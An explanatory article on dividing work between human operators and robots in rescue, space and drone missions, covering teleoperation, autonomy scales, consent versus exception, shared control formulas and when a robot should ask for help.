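# Human Roles Between Teleoperation and Full Autonomy in Rescue, Space and Drone Robotics

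## Why are robots neither driven entirely by hand nor left entirely alone?

Rescue robots, spacecraft and drones go where people cannot go safely or cheaply, and their designers must decide how much of the work the machine does without help. One extreme is teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. The other is full autonomy, in which the robot carries out the whole task without human input once it has started. A range of arrangements falls between the two, with a person advising, supervising or temporarily taking over. The case for these arrangements starts with the failings of each extreme.

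A rescue team might send a tracked robot, about the size of a large suitcase, into a burned building that firefighters can't enter because the floors may not hold. The robot has cameras on its front, back and arm, and a laser scanner that measures distances. It must get through the door, cross the debris and search the rooms for a victim. Its operator sits in a vehicle 200 metres away.

An operator who steers a robot's every movement with a joystick is teleoperating it. Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, quote the engineer Thomas Sheridan's classic definition of teleoperation as "direct and continuous control". Because the control is continuous, the search stops when the operator's hand leaves the joystick. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a vocabulary from the US standards agency, defines the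 term more loosely and also includes a person who gives the robot one small goal after another without a break. Sheridan's narrower definition is more useful for comparing the extremes, since a person who only sets goals has already handed over part of the driving.

A rescue robot is fully autonomous if the operator presses a start button and waits for the victim's position. The robot then has to run the whole loop that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call "see, think, act" in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Its sensors detect walls and doorways, its software builds a map and chooses which room to search next, its tracks move, and its sensors take new readings from the new position. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) distinguishes automated equipment, which follows rigid rules, from autonomous systems, which work out several courses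 of action and choose one. A rescue robot has to make this kind of choice when a corridor is full of fallen ceiling.

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does itself. A robot that brakes on its own before a wall but is otherwise steered by an operator has a low level of autonomy. One that drives itself to a point the operator has clicked on a map has a higher level. Engineers have drawn up several scales of autonomy, with different human roles at each level.

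### Driving by hand

Delay is the oldest complaint about teleoperation. The picture takes time to reach the operator, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. If these delays total one second, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels another half metre before it begins to brake. Delay affects steering even more. The operator turns left, sees nothing happen, turns further left, and then watches the robot swing past the doorway. The correction then overshoots the other way. Goodrich and colleagues note that even small delays can cause such oscillations. Operators can avoid them by moving a little, then stopping until the picture catches up before moving again, which is safe but very slow.

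A lost link is worse than a slow one, because a purely teleoperated robot without a link has no driver. Radio works poorly in damaged buildings. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission similar to the example above. In late 2024, a team drove a tracked robot into a fire-damaged German chemical plant to open a valve beside a reactor that held explosive gas. The operators worked from more than 200 metres away. They could not set up Wi-Fi over that distance in the time they had, partly because brick walls reinforced with steel weakened the signal. Instead, they sent everything over the manufacturer's own low-bandwidth radio, with two repeaters on nearby roofs. That link held, but a drone meant to give a second view of the valve had to break off its indoor flight because its radio did not reach far enough into the building.

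Even over a good link, the operator has to work out what is going on from a few pictures. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. NIST calls these perception, comprehension and projection. The operator of the search robot sees a dark patch on the floor, recognises it as a hole and not a puddle, and foresees that the left track will drop into it. Any of the three can go wrong while the others are fine. According to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), awareness when navigating and inspecting through a robot involves judging clearance, keeping track of the route, locating targets, and relating each camera view to the robot's body. The last matters because if the arm camera has turned to the left, "forward" on the screen is no longer forward for the tracks.

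Driving a robot by hand is hard when the operator relies on cameras. *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) attributes operators' trouble judging the distance to obstacles to a limited field of view and poor depth perception. Adding cameras helps only up to a point, because the operator has to combine the views. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) reports that camera views scattered over several windows put a considerable mental load on the operator.

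The operators in the chemical plant had three camera views and a drawing of the robot's joints. There was little light, a knock against the reactor could have set off an explosion, and the robot gave no warning of collisions or tipping over. The research team had a sensor box with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and driver-assistance software, but left it off the robot because it needed Wi-Fi and had no protection against corrosive air. Driving the short distance to the valve took about ten minutes, and a member of the plant's crisis team had to pick out the right reactor on the screen. The team opened the valve, so teleoperation can work in such a place, but it took time and very careful people. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think a robot able to drive itself to a marked point would have been particularly useful, since everyone knew beforehand where the reactor stood.

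The demand that a task places on the operator is called workload. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, or Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has six scales:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took.
- Physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and the like.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the pace of the task created.
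- Performance: how successful the person thinks they were, and how satisfied they are with that.
- Effort: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to reach that level.
- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

Each answer becomes a rating from 0 to 100, with the performance scale running from good to poor so that a high number is always bad. In the full procedure in NASA's manual, the operator also compares all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale is chosen, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each scale's weight times its rating, divided by 15. If the operator chooses mental demand in all five of its pairs and rates it at 80, it adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points. A scale that is never chosen adds nothing, however high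 its rating.

The index measures how demanding a stretch of work felt, not how tired the person is. An earlier version had a fatigue scale, but NASA's researchers dropped it because they found it irrelevant to workload. Fatigue matters a great deal in a search that lasts all night, since continuous control gives the driver no natural pause. A low score after a 20-minute trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the driver will cope in the sixth hour. Relief drivers solve the problem only by adding people, and if every robot needs its own driver, the number of people grows with the number of robots.

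### Leaving the robot alone

In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), Sellner, Heger and colleagues gave the standard reason for not making robots fully autonomous: in an open and changing environment, designers would have to foresee and provide for a prohibitively large number of contingencies. Some robots now learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, but much of the difficulty remains. Gammelli and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still say that robots outside the factory inevitably meet novel situations that nobody can specify exhaustively in advance. They add that such robots cannot count on continuous human supervision either.

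In the burned building, dust can settle on the scanner, and smoke can reflect its laser as if it were solid. The tracks slip on wet rubble, so the software, which counts their turns, places the robot two metres further down the corridor than it is. The software also has no model for some obstacles, such as a cable too thin for the scanner to detect or a flat floor that will not bear the robot's weight. Learning from data does not remove this weakness, because the data come mostly from ordinary places. Lichtenfeld and colleagues expect object detectors to do worse on burned and deformed objects, which rarely appear in training sets. A person lying under grey dust is probably hard to detect for the same reason.

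A fault that stops the robot is the better kind, since everybody can see it. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, uses the term silent failure for the other kind, in which the system keeps running, with high apparent confidence, on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. The example is a robot in a warehouse aisle. Before it moves, it should check that it can stop in the space available. The stopping distance is

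d = vτ + v²/2a + m

where v is the speed, τ the lag between seeing and braking, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a lag of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If something blocks the sensors' view, so that they can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the robot should stay where it is. Now suppose that the robot relies on an old map, made before somebody left a pallet in the aisle. The map shows plenty of room, the check passes, and the robot drives into the pallet. The arithmetic was right and one of the inputs was wrong, and nothing inside the robot raised an alarm.

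The search robot can fail in the same way without hitting anything. It might mark a room as searched even though its camera was pointing at a collapsed shelf, then move on to the next room. Its report would look complete, but a victim could still be in the room.

Another argument for keeping a person involved would still apply if the software improved. Goodrich and colleagues point out that a human operator provides moral accountability in work as different as elder care and military robotics. Their argument concerns who should answer for a decision, and it does not show that the person makes the decision better.

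### Robustness

Both extremes lack robustness, which is how reliably a robot completes its task despite faults, disturbances and situations that the designers did not foresee. Robustness is broader than fault tolerance, which NIST defines as continuing normal operation despite hardware or software faults. A robot could tolerate every fault its designers listed and still drive onto a floor they had wrongly assumed was solid.

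People easily confuse robustness with speed and with average performance in calm conditions. A robot that crosses the building in eight minutes is not more robust than one that takes fifteen, though speed does count towards success when the victim has only an hour. Suppose robot A finds the victim in 95 of 100 runs in a clean, well-lit building, but in only 40 of 100 when there is smoke and one camera has failed. Robot B finds the victim in 85 and 75 runs under the same two conditions. A would do better in a clean-building demonstration, but B is more robust, and it finds more victims overall if more than about 22% of missions meet the bad conditions. That share is surely much higher for a machine built to enter burned buildings. An experiment in which nothing goes wrong can therefore provide good evidence about speed and workload, but rather little about robustness.

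### Different failures

Designers combine human and robot control in the hope that the two fail in different ways, so that each can correct the other's failures. A robot's performance does not vary with mood or personality, as *Generalized Behavior Framework for Mobile Robots Teaming With Humans in Harsh Environments* observes, but its abilities are limited and tied to particular contexts. People tire and lose track of which way the camera is facing, but they can recognize that a strange heap in a corner is a person under a blanket. Sellner and colleagues conclude that a robot team should work mostly on its own and draw on people's flexible problem-solving when it meets a problem it cannot resolve, or when human control brings a significant benefit. A robot can also correct its driver's mistakes, for example by refusing to drive off a ledge.

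This only works if somebody or something notices the failure, and if control passes while there is still time to put it right. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on these conditions. Let p be the chance that the robot fails when it works alone. Let n be the share of those failures that the person or the system notices in time, and r the share of noticed failures that the person then repairs. Adding a person also does some harm, so let c be the chance that the person spoils a run which would have gone well, say by taking over needlessly and steering into a wall. The chance of failure for the pair is then

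p(1 − nr) + (1 − p)c

These examples use p = 0.30, r = 0.9 and c = 0.05, again invented values, and assume the operator is equally skilled in each case. If the pair notices 80% of failures in time, the risk falls from 30% to about 12%. If it notices 20%, the risk falls only to 28%, which hardly justifies the operator's wages. If it notices 10%, the risk rises to nearly 31%, so the robot would do better alone.

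The failures that matter most are hard to notice because they give no signal. Separate monitoring software helps, but *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that one such monitor missed 3 of 18 failures on a real packing task. A person watching the video may catch what the software misses, such as a pallet that is visible on the screen but absent from the map. But the person sees the building through the robot's own cameras, so mud on the lens blinds both, and they fail in the same way. The case for pairing a person with a robot is therefore strongest when the person knows something the robot doesn't, whether from a second camera, a floor plan or long experience of burned buildings.

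How quickly help must arrive depends on the failure. A robot that has wandered into a dead end can wait ten minutes, while one tipping backwards on a staircase has perhaps a second. *RESCUE* (2026), on alarms for robots that run on learned behaviour, evaluates an alarm by whether acting on it lowers the expected cost of finishing the task, so a correct alarm that comes too late to act on has no value. Whether a failure is still recoverable also depends on what the helper can do and how much time is left for the task.

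Rescue, space and drone work differ a good deal on these points. In rescue, the delay is usually a fraction of a second, though the link may drop when a robot goes behind a wall. There are only one or a few robots, and if one fails, the victim may die or the robot may block the only corridor. In space, a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and between about six and 45 minutes for Mars, so nobody on Earth can react in time to stop a rover tipping over, and nobody can go and set it upright. Space missions have mostly involved many people behind a single expensive machine, although Sellner and colleagues envisage a few operators on Earth overseeing many teams of robots in orbit. With drones, the pressure is to have each person handle more machines. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*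 that more autonomy gives the operator free time, which tends to be filled with more robots. Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Robot Interface*, cite a US Army demonstration with ground vehicles that put the realistic number at several per soldier in quiet conditions and one per soldier under attack. Cutting the power is also less of an option for drones than for ground robots. NIST notes that an emergency stop may be usable only before take-off or after landing, so a drone in trouble has to keep flying while somebody works out what to do.

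## What are the intermediate levels, and what does the person do at each?

Engineers have been listing the many ways to divide work between person and robot since the 1970s. Most of the lists rank levels of autonomy, from a machine that only carries out commands to one that operates without a person's involvement. These lists describe the machine's share of the work better than the person's, so researchers have also named the roles a person can play.

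A single obstacle is enough to compare the levels. The search robot in the burned building reaches an office doorway partly blocked by a fallen metal cabinet. The remaining gap is 80 centimetres wide, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. A strip of soft ceiling insulation hangs across the gap. The laser scanner registers it as a wall, but a person who studies the camera picture for a few seconds can see that it would bend. The robot could push through, detour to the office's other door, or leave the room for later.

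### The ten-rung ladder

The best-known scale comes from work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their arms, and how much of that control a computer could take on. They did not expect a completely autonomous machine to cope in such a place, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefit without one. Later authors boiled their table down to ten rungs:

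1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
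9. The computer acts and reports only if it judges that it should.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

At the doorway, a robot at level 2 shows the operator all three options, one at level 4 recommends the detour, and one at level 7 takes the detour and then tells the operator.

Different parts of the scale measure different things. From level 1 to level 4, the computer contributes more to each decision, but the person still takes every action. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person doesn't respond. From level 7 upwards, the robot always acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person.

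The short list also keeps only the computer's side of the original table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to that original, which ran to three pages and had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them. Its title also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one choice at one doorway, so a whole robot or mission need not fit a single level.

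### Consent and exception

At rung 5, management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the person to approve it. At rung 6, management by exception, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. The two can look almost identical on the screen, because in both cases the operator reads that the robot intends to take the detour and can stop it.

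When the operator is busy, consent delays the robot, while exception lets its errors through. Suppose the operator is on the radio to the fire chief for a minute. Under consent, the robot waits in the corridor for that minute. Under exception with a 15-second window, it leaves the doorway long before the call ends, and the operator may never learn that there was a way in. A broken radio link has the same effect as a busy operator, unless the designers make the robot wait for confirmation that its message arrived.

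The length of the window matters as much as the choice between the two. It must cover the signal's round trip and the time a person needs to look at the picture and think. The delay to the Moon is tolerable, but the delay to Mars is so long that it is rarely worth announcing each manoeuvre in advance.

Shipping organisations include both arrangements in their guidance but name them differently. The National Academies compare several of these scales. In the British industry's code of practice, a "directed" vessel acts only on command or with permission (consent), while a "delegated" vessel reports its planned action and carries it out after a set time if nobody objects (exception). But Bureau Veritas, a certification agency, uses "human delegated" for a ship whose operator must confirm its decisions, which is consent. A buyer who orders a "delegated" vessel could therefore get either arrangement.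 The American Bureau of Shipping draws one of its main boundaries between the two arrangements. It classes a machine that waits for approval as passive decision support, and one that only allows a veto as a machine function with human help.

### Splitting the scale up

A robot may need little help with one part of its work and a lot with another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore gave each of four stages its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For the search robot, acquisition means pointing the cameras and the scanner. Analysis turns the readings into a map, which shows the strip of insulation as a wall. Selection means choosing the detour, and action means driving it.

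An example with invented numbers shows why the split helps. Robot A has level 9 for acquisition and analysis and level 1 for decision and action. It scans the building and labels the obstacles, and a person steers. Robot B has these levels reversed. A person marks up a floor plan by hand, and the robot picks the route and drives it. Both average 5. If the strip of insulation is marked as a wall, the robot made the mistake in the first case and the person made it in the second, and the remedies differ. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, cites the researchers Miller and Parasuraman, who observed that a single level for a whole job is an average over its subtasks.

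Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging each choice first by its effects on the person: workload, situation awareness, complacency (no longer checking a machine that is usually right) and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

*Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023) also applies the four stages to farm robots, using the ten-point scale for the decision and action stages. Bureau Veritas has a similar set of columns in its shipping table. The table shows a weakness in its scale, because the system does everything in all four columns at both of the top two degrees. Those degrees differ only in whether the ship keeps the human informed or contacts them only in an emergency.

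NIST's ALFUS framework considers more than the division of labour between person and robot. It rates an unmanned system on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from human help. On a scale that measured only independence, a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room would rank above a search robot that needs human input every ten minutes. The search robot may still be more capable, because its mission and environment are harder. However, the three axes often give no overall ranking, since one robot can be ahead on mission complexity and behind on independence.

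### A scale made for robots

Sheridan and Verplank's rungs would fit a computer on a desk nearly as well as a machine with tracks. In 2014 Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, which starts from the robot's own loop of sensing, planning and acting. Their ten levels are:

- Manual: the person senses, plans and acts.
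- Teleoperation: the person senses and plans, and the robot helps with the movement, for example by closing its gripper.
- Assisted teleoperation: the person drives, but the robot steps in, for example by steering away from a wall.
- Batch processing: the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out.
- Decision support: both draw up plans, the person picks one and the robot carries it out.
- Shared control with human initiative: the robot does the whole task, and the person may step in with new goals or plans.
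- Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the whole task, and asks for help if it gets into difficulty.
- Executive control: the person gives an abstract goal, and the robot works out the rest.
- Supervisory control: the robot does the whole task while the person watches continuously and can override it.
- Full autonomy: the robot needs nobody.

Beer and her co-authors use "shared control" to describe people stepping in from time to time, but control engineers usually use it to mean combining human and robot commands at the same moment.

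Under the paper's guidelines, a designer choosing a level first asks what the robot has to do, in what surroundings, how bad an error would be and who would be responsible for it. The designer then asks which parts of the sensing, planning and acting the robot should do, and how well it can do them. After that, the designer chooses a level and checks it against the likely effects on people, such as their situation awareness and willingness to rely on the robot. In the burned building, the robot might drive itself along clear corridors while the operator decides whether a room is empty. This order is sensible because the choice of level follows from the analysis. However, the guidelines don't specify how much weight to give each consideration, so two careful engineers could follow them and choose levels that are two steps apart.

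### Who holds the goal, the decision and the motion

Saying who sets the goal, who makes the decisions and who controls the motion describes the person's role more clearly than a level number on an autonomy scale. For example, the goal might be to search an office, a decision might be whether to go through a gap, and controlling the motion would mean steering and braking.

| Role | Goal | Decision | Motion |
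|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperator | Person | Person | Person |
| Operator under safeguarded teleoperation | Person | Person | Person, unless the robot refuses |
| Waypoint-setter | Person | Person, point by point | Robot |
| Supervisor | Person | Robot, unless the person steps in | Robot |
| Advisor | Robot, once the mission has begun | Robot, after asking | Robot |

A teleoperator sees the strip of insulation on the camera, recognises it and drives through. The robot's mistaken map does no harm because it doesn't affect the tracks. But nothing prevents the left track from catching the cabinet, and the operator has to judge a clearance of ten centimetres on each side from a video picture.

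In safeguarded teleoperation, the person steers, but the robot can reject unsafe commands. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, describes a version for small wheeled robots. The robot uses sonar readings to work out where it can safely move, and predicts where its present course will take it. If that is outside the safe region, it rejects the course and needs a new direction. At the doorway, this robot would protect the track from the cabinet, but it would also avoid the insulation and so could not take the only short way in. A rescue team would want a button to switch the safeguard off, and the operator would then use ordinary teleoperation for the next two metres.

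An operator who sets waypoints clicks on the floor beyond the door, and the robot drives there. Crandall and Goodrich gave their operators a few kinds of map icons to mark goals, directions to take from particular places, and places to avoid. The robot adds up the pull and push of these icons to choose a direction. The operator can put a goal inside the office, but even one who understands the doorway better than the robot does has no icon for telling it that the strip is soft and can be pushed gently. The robot would treat the strip as an obstacle and look for a way around it.

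Setting waypoints, rather than steering continuously, gives the person time to do other things. Crandall and Goodrich describe this with a curve that plots a robot's effectiveness against neglect, roughly the time since a person last attended to it. A teleoperated robot's effectiveness starts high and drops almost at once, while a fully autonomous robot's starts lower and stays level. A robot with waypoints is in between, and keeps going until it runs out of points or gets stuck. They argue that neglecting a robot is like adding a delay to its radio link, so methods invented for distant robots also suit neglected ones. They add that, as a rule of thumb, the more autonomous the mode, the narrower the range of tasks the robot can handle in it.

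The supervisor sets goals, watches progress and steps in when needed. Told to search the second floor, the robot chooses the rooms, the routes and the speed. It maps a piece of insulation in the doorway as a wall and sets off on a detour. It raises no alarm, because detours are normal, so the supervisor has to spot the error on the camera unprompted. The supervisor can then correct the map or take the joystick. If the supervisor is looking at another screen, the search loses several minutes or the room goes unsearched.

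When the person is an advisor, the robot notices when it needs help. *Collaborative Control* (1999), by Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur, reverses the usual relationship by having the robot treat the person as a source of information alongside its own sensors and ask questions as it works. At the doorway, it would send a picture and ask whether it could drive through. If the person says yes, it tries the gap. If no answer comes, it carries on as best it can, here by taking the detour. The person never touches the controls in either case.

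Under management by consent, the robot may not move until a person approves. An advisor only supplies information, and the robot decides how to use it, so the search can continue while the advisor is away from the desk. The robot must, however, detect when it needs advice. If its scanner mistakenly reports a wall with full confidence, the robot has no reason to ask, so much depends on the rule for when it asks.

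In 2003, Jean Scholtz, a computer scientist at NIST, proposed five roles for people around a robot, including some who don't sit at its controls. The supervisor oversees the whole situation and sets the goals. The operator controls the robot directly or adjusts its software when its behaviour goes wrong. The mechanic repairs the hardware, then checks that the robot behaves properly again. The teammate works beside the robot and may give it orders, but only within the supervisor's goals. The bystander shares the space but has no training and little control, except perhaps to make the robot stop by standing in front of it.

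In a building that firefighters could enter, a teammate in the corridor would pull the insulation down in two seconds, which no software could match. The victim in the office is a bystander who has to make sense of a machine coming through the doorway in the dark. One person may also change roles within a minute. An operator at a doorway might advise, then drive the robot through the gap, then go back to supervising, and would need different information on the screen for each of these three roles.

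### Mixing commands or taking turns

In all these roles, person and robot can share the motion in one of two ways. They can take turns, so that each has full control for a while, or they can both steer at once. The second is shared control, and its simplest form is a weighted sum:

u = a·u_human + b·u_robot, with a + b = 1

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, such as a speed or a rate of turn. The weight a is the person's share of that command, and b is the robot's. With a = 1 the person teleoperates the robot, and with a = 0 the joystick does nothing. Designers can keep the weights fixed or let them vary, for example by increasing the robot's share as it nears an obstacle.

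Suppose the operator at the doorway commands 0.5 metres per second, but the robot's software mistakes the strip for a wall and commands zero. With a = 0.6, the tracks turn at 0.3 metres per second and the robot pushes slowly through the strip, which is reasonable. But the same calculation would drive the robot into a real wall at 0.3 metres per second. Many systems need both blending and the veto used in safeguarded teleoperation, because blending only reduces a bad command, while the veto stops it completely.

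Averaging can also produce an action that neither the operator nor the robot chose. Suppose a fallen beam lies in the middle of a corridor, with room to pass on either side. The operator steers left at 20 degrees per second and the robot steers right at the same rate. With equal weights, the commands cancel and the robot drives straight into the beam, though either plan would have avoided it. Blending works when the operator and the robot have roughly the same plan and correct each other's small errors. When their plans differ, one of them has to yield.

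Crandall and Goodrich's robot blends the operator's joystick command with readings from its ring of 16 sonars. It drives in the direction of the sum of eight vectors, one from the joystick and one from each of the seven sonars nearest to the joystick's direction. The joystick vector points where the operator wants to go and has a length of 1.4 at full push. A sonar that detects nothing within about 1.65 metres adds a vector in its own direction, with a length of up to 1. A sonar that detects something within about a metre adds a vector in the opposite direction, which gets longer the closer the object is, up to a length of 0.8. If the nearest object is between those two distances, the sonar adds nothing.

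Say the operator pushes the stick straight at a door post. The forward sonar and its neighbour on the right both detect the post at half the warning distance, the neighbour on the left sees clear space, and the other four abstain. The forward sonar votes −0.4, the right one −0.35 and the left one +1. Neighbouring sonars point 22.5 degrees apart, so the forward part of the total is

1.4 − 0.4 + (1 − 0.35) × cos 22.5° ≈ 1.60

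and the leftward part is

(1 + 0.35) × sin 22.5° ≈ 0.52.

The robot heads about 18 degrees to the left of where the operator pointed, and clears the post if the operator keeps pushing and the votes continue. The weights do not add up to 1 as they do in the simple formula, but dividing them all by the same number would not change the direction. Crandall and Goodrich thought this help took a lot of work off the operator, but they had not yet tested it.

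The same program also runs the other modes, and only the source of the first vote changes between them. If that vote comes from the icons on the map, the robot follows waypoints. If the vote always points straight ahead, the robot wanders on its own. This is a simple way to build variable autonomy, in which the level of autonomy can change during a task. In this system only the operator switches modes. Whether the robot should also be able to switch them is a separate dispute.

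Taking turns avoids averaging two conflicting commands, because only one party steers at any moment. But if the robot is turning left when the operator takes over with the stick pointing right, the tracks jerk unless the software reconciles the two positions before the operator's commands take effect. The operator also has to work out which way the robot faces, how fast it's going and what it was about to do, which someone who has been steering jointly all along already knows. On the other hand, joint steering occupies a person the entire time, so one operator can't do it with four drones at once. The choice is also unsettled in driving, where de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, treat it as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

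### The case against levels

For the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy. It concluded that the studies did little to help designers and were even "counter-productive". The task force supported autonomy itself, and criticized the armed forces for making too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing.

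Their main objection was that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. Levels also suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, when it can be at several at once. Within the same minute, the search robot may brake at level 7, choose its route at level 5, look for victims at level 4 and leave every closed door to the operator. The Defense Science Board also saw practical damage. Programmes had treated the levels as a roadmap, making each next level the next target, and had ended up with machines that performed particular functions but lacked resilience overall. This is the judgement of an expert panel, and no experiment compared programmes that used levels with programmes that did not.

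Instead of using levels, the task force wanted designers to ask which tasks fall to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle's operator through the team leader to the mission commander. Designers should also ask how that division changes between mission phases, and state what each choice gives up. A robot that software has tuned to perform optimally in familiar situations becomes brittle in unfamiliar ones, and a planner that saves effort by checking less can lock the team into a wrong plan. Both trade-offs directly affect robustness, but a system's level number doesn't show them.

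Johnson and colleagues criticize the idea of ranking autonomy in levels, because the word has two meanings. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A robot that can do an entire search but starts each step only on command is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, so a scale that puts it in the middle describes neither property correctly.

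They also do not accept that a higher rung always means more power for the machine. On rung 3, the computer shortens the list of options. If the search robot classifies the doorway as blocked, it leaves "push through" off the list. The operator can then choose only between taking the detour and leaving the room for later, so the robot has already made the decision that mattered. A robot on rung 5 that proposed pushing through and waited for approval would leave its operator with more control.

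Johnson and colleagues' deeper criticism is that levels leave out what the human and the computer need from each other. For example, two robots might both need the operator's consent to take a detour, which puts both on rung 5. The first shows only a line of text asking for approval. The second adds the camera picture, the width of the gap and a note that the scanner cannot tell cloth from brick. The operator has a fair chance of spotting an error with the second robot and almost none with the first. Johnson and colleagues propose that designers instead draw up a table that lists, for every function, what each party depends on the other for. The human may need the reasons behind a proposal and the computer's confidence in it, while the computer may need the human's preferences and limits. The table also includes help that is not strictly necessary, such as a warning or a remark that one is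 running late. They suspect, from observation rather than measurement, that this kind of help separates great teams from good ones.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy and found that 238 of them used the word without stating or implying a definition. They also object to the assumption behind many scales that the human's and robot's shares add up to a fixed total, so that if the human does 90%, the robot does 10%. A swarm of drones can be very busy pursuing its goals while its operator is very busy too, and when a robot wanders aimlessly, neither the robot nor the person is doing much with a purpose. Kim and colleagues think that this explains some contradictory findings. One study reports that people trust a more autonomous robot more, and another that they trust it less, but the first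 appears to measure how rarely a person intervenes and the second how clever the robot seems.

### What the defenders say

Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". On this view, most of the criticism applies to a misuse of the levels. The table covered one decision at a time, and a designer who uses it that way avoids the problem with averages. The four-stage model addresses much of the remaining criticism because it was designed to show which function is automated. Its developers also wrote that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, which is close to what the critics say.

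Researchers also need names for the conditions they compare. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes a system in which people direct a household robot with their eyes and brain signals, at three levels. At the first, they steer it around the kitchen with their gaze. At the second, they only look at a landmark and the robot drives there, while most of the rest stays the same. At the third, they give only their overall intention, such as which drink they want. Labels like these do no harm, because each comes with a description of what the person does. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) sorts hospital robots into low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy, but also asks for a report on four points: what the robot can do physically, what the software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and which human sets the goals, approves risky actions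 and remains accountable.

Levels are harder to defend as a way to predict how operators will fare. If they are to guide design, an engineer should be able to use them to estimate, for instance, how much situation awareness a crew will lose when the machine moves up two levels. In an exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what people observe. Kaber's explanation is that outcomes probably depend on more than how people process information. A laboratory finding that level 6 worked better than level 5 is therefore hard to apply to a burned building without knowing how long the operator had to veto the machine's action, what the screen showed, and what else the operator had to do.

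## How does a robot decide when to ask for help?

A robot that asks for help at every doubtful doorway saves its operator little work, but if it never asks, it may stay stuck behind a fallen cabinet until its battery runs out. Sellner and colleagues had three robots build a square frame out of beams and connectors. Their system estimates how long a job would take if the robot made the next attempt and how long it would take if a person did, then picks the quicker option. They chose this over fixed rules, such as "try twice, then call", because no fixed rule can cover every exceptional case.

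### Comparing expected times

An attempt can succeed or fail, so the expected time if the robot tries next is

P(success) × time to succeed + P(failure) × (time to fail + expected time of the best next step)

The calculation branches after a failure, because the best next step may be another attempt by the robot or a call to the person. The system does the same calculation for the person and compares the two results when a task starts and after each failure.

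As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the search robot is trying to open a door with its arm. A successful attempt takes 60 seconds. A failed one takes 100, because the robot has to back off and reset. Its chance of success is 0.75 on the first try but only 0.4 on the second. The operator always succeeds, in 150 seconds, and must take over after two robot failures. The place to start is the second try, which has an expected time of

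0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (100 + 150) = 174 seconds.

The operator needs only 150, so the robot should ask for help after one failure. The expected time from the beginning is therefore

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (100 + 150) = 107.5 seconds,

which is better than calling the operator straight away. The robot should try once and then ask.

The best time to ask for help depends on how fast the operator is. If the operator needs H seconds, including the time to get oriented, letting the robot try a second time takes 84 + 0.6H seconds on average. That is less than H when H is above 210, so with a slower operator the robot should try again before asking. An operator who needs 150 seconds at the controls and 70 to work out what the robot was doing takes 220 seconds, which is above that threshold. An operator who needs less than about 93 seconds should open the door from the start.

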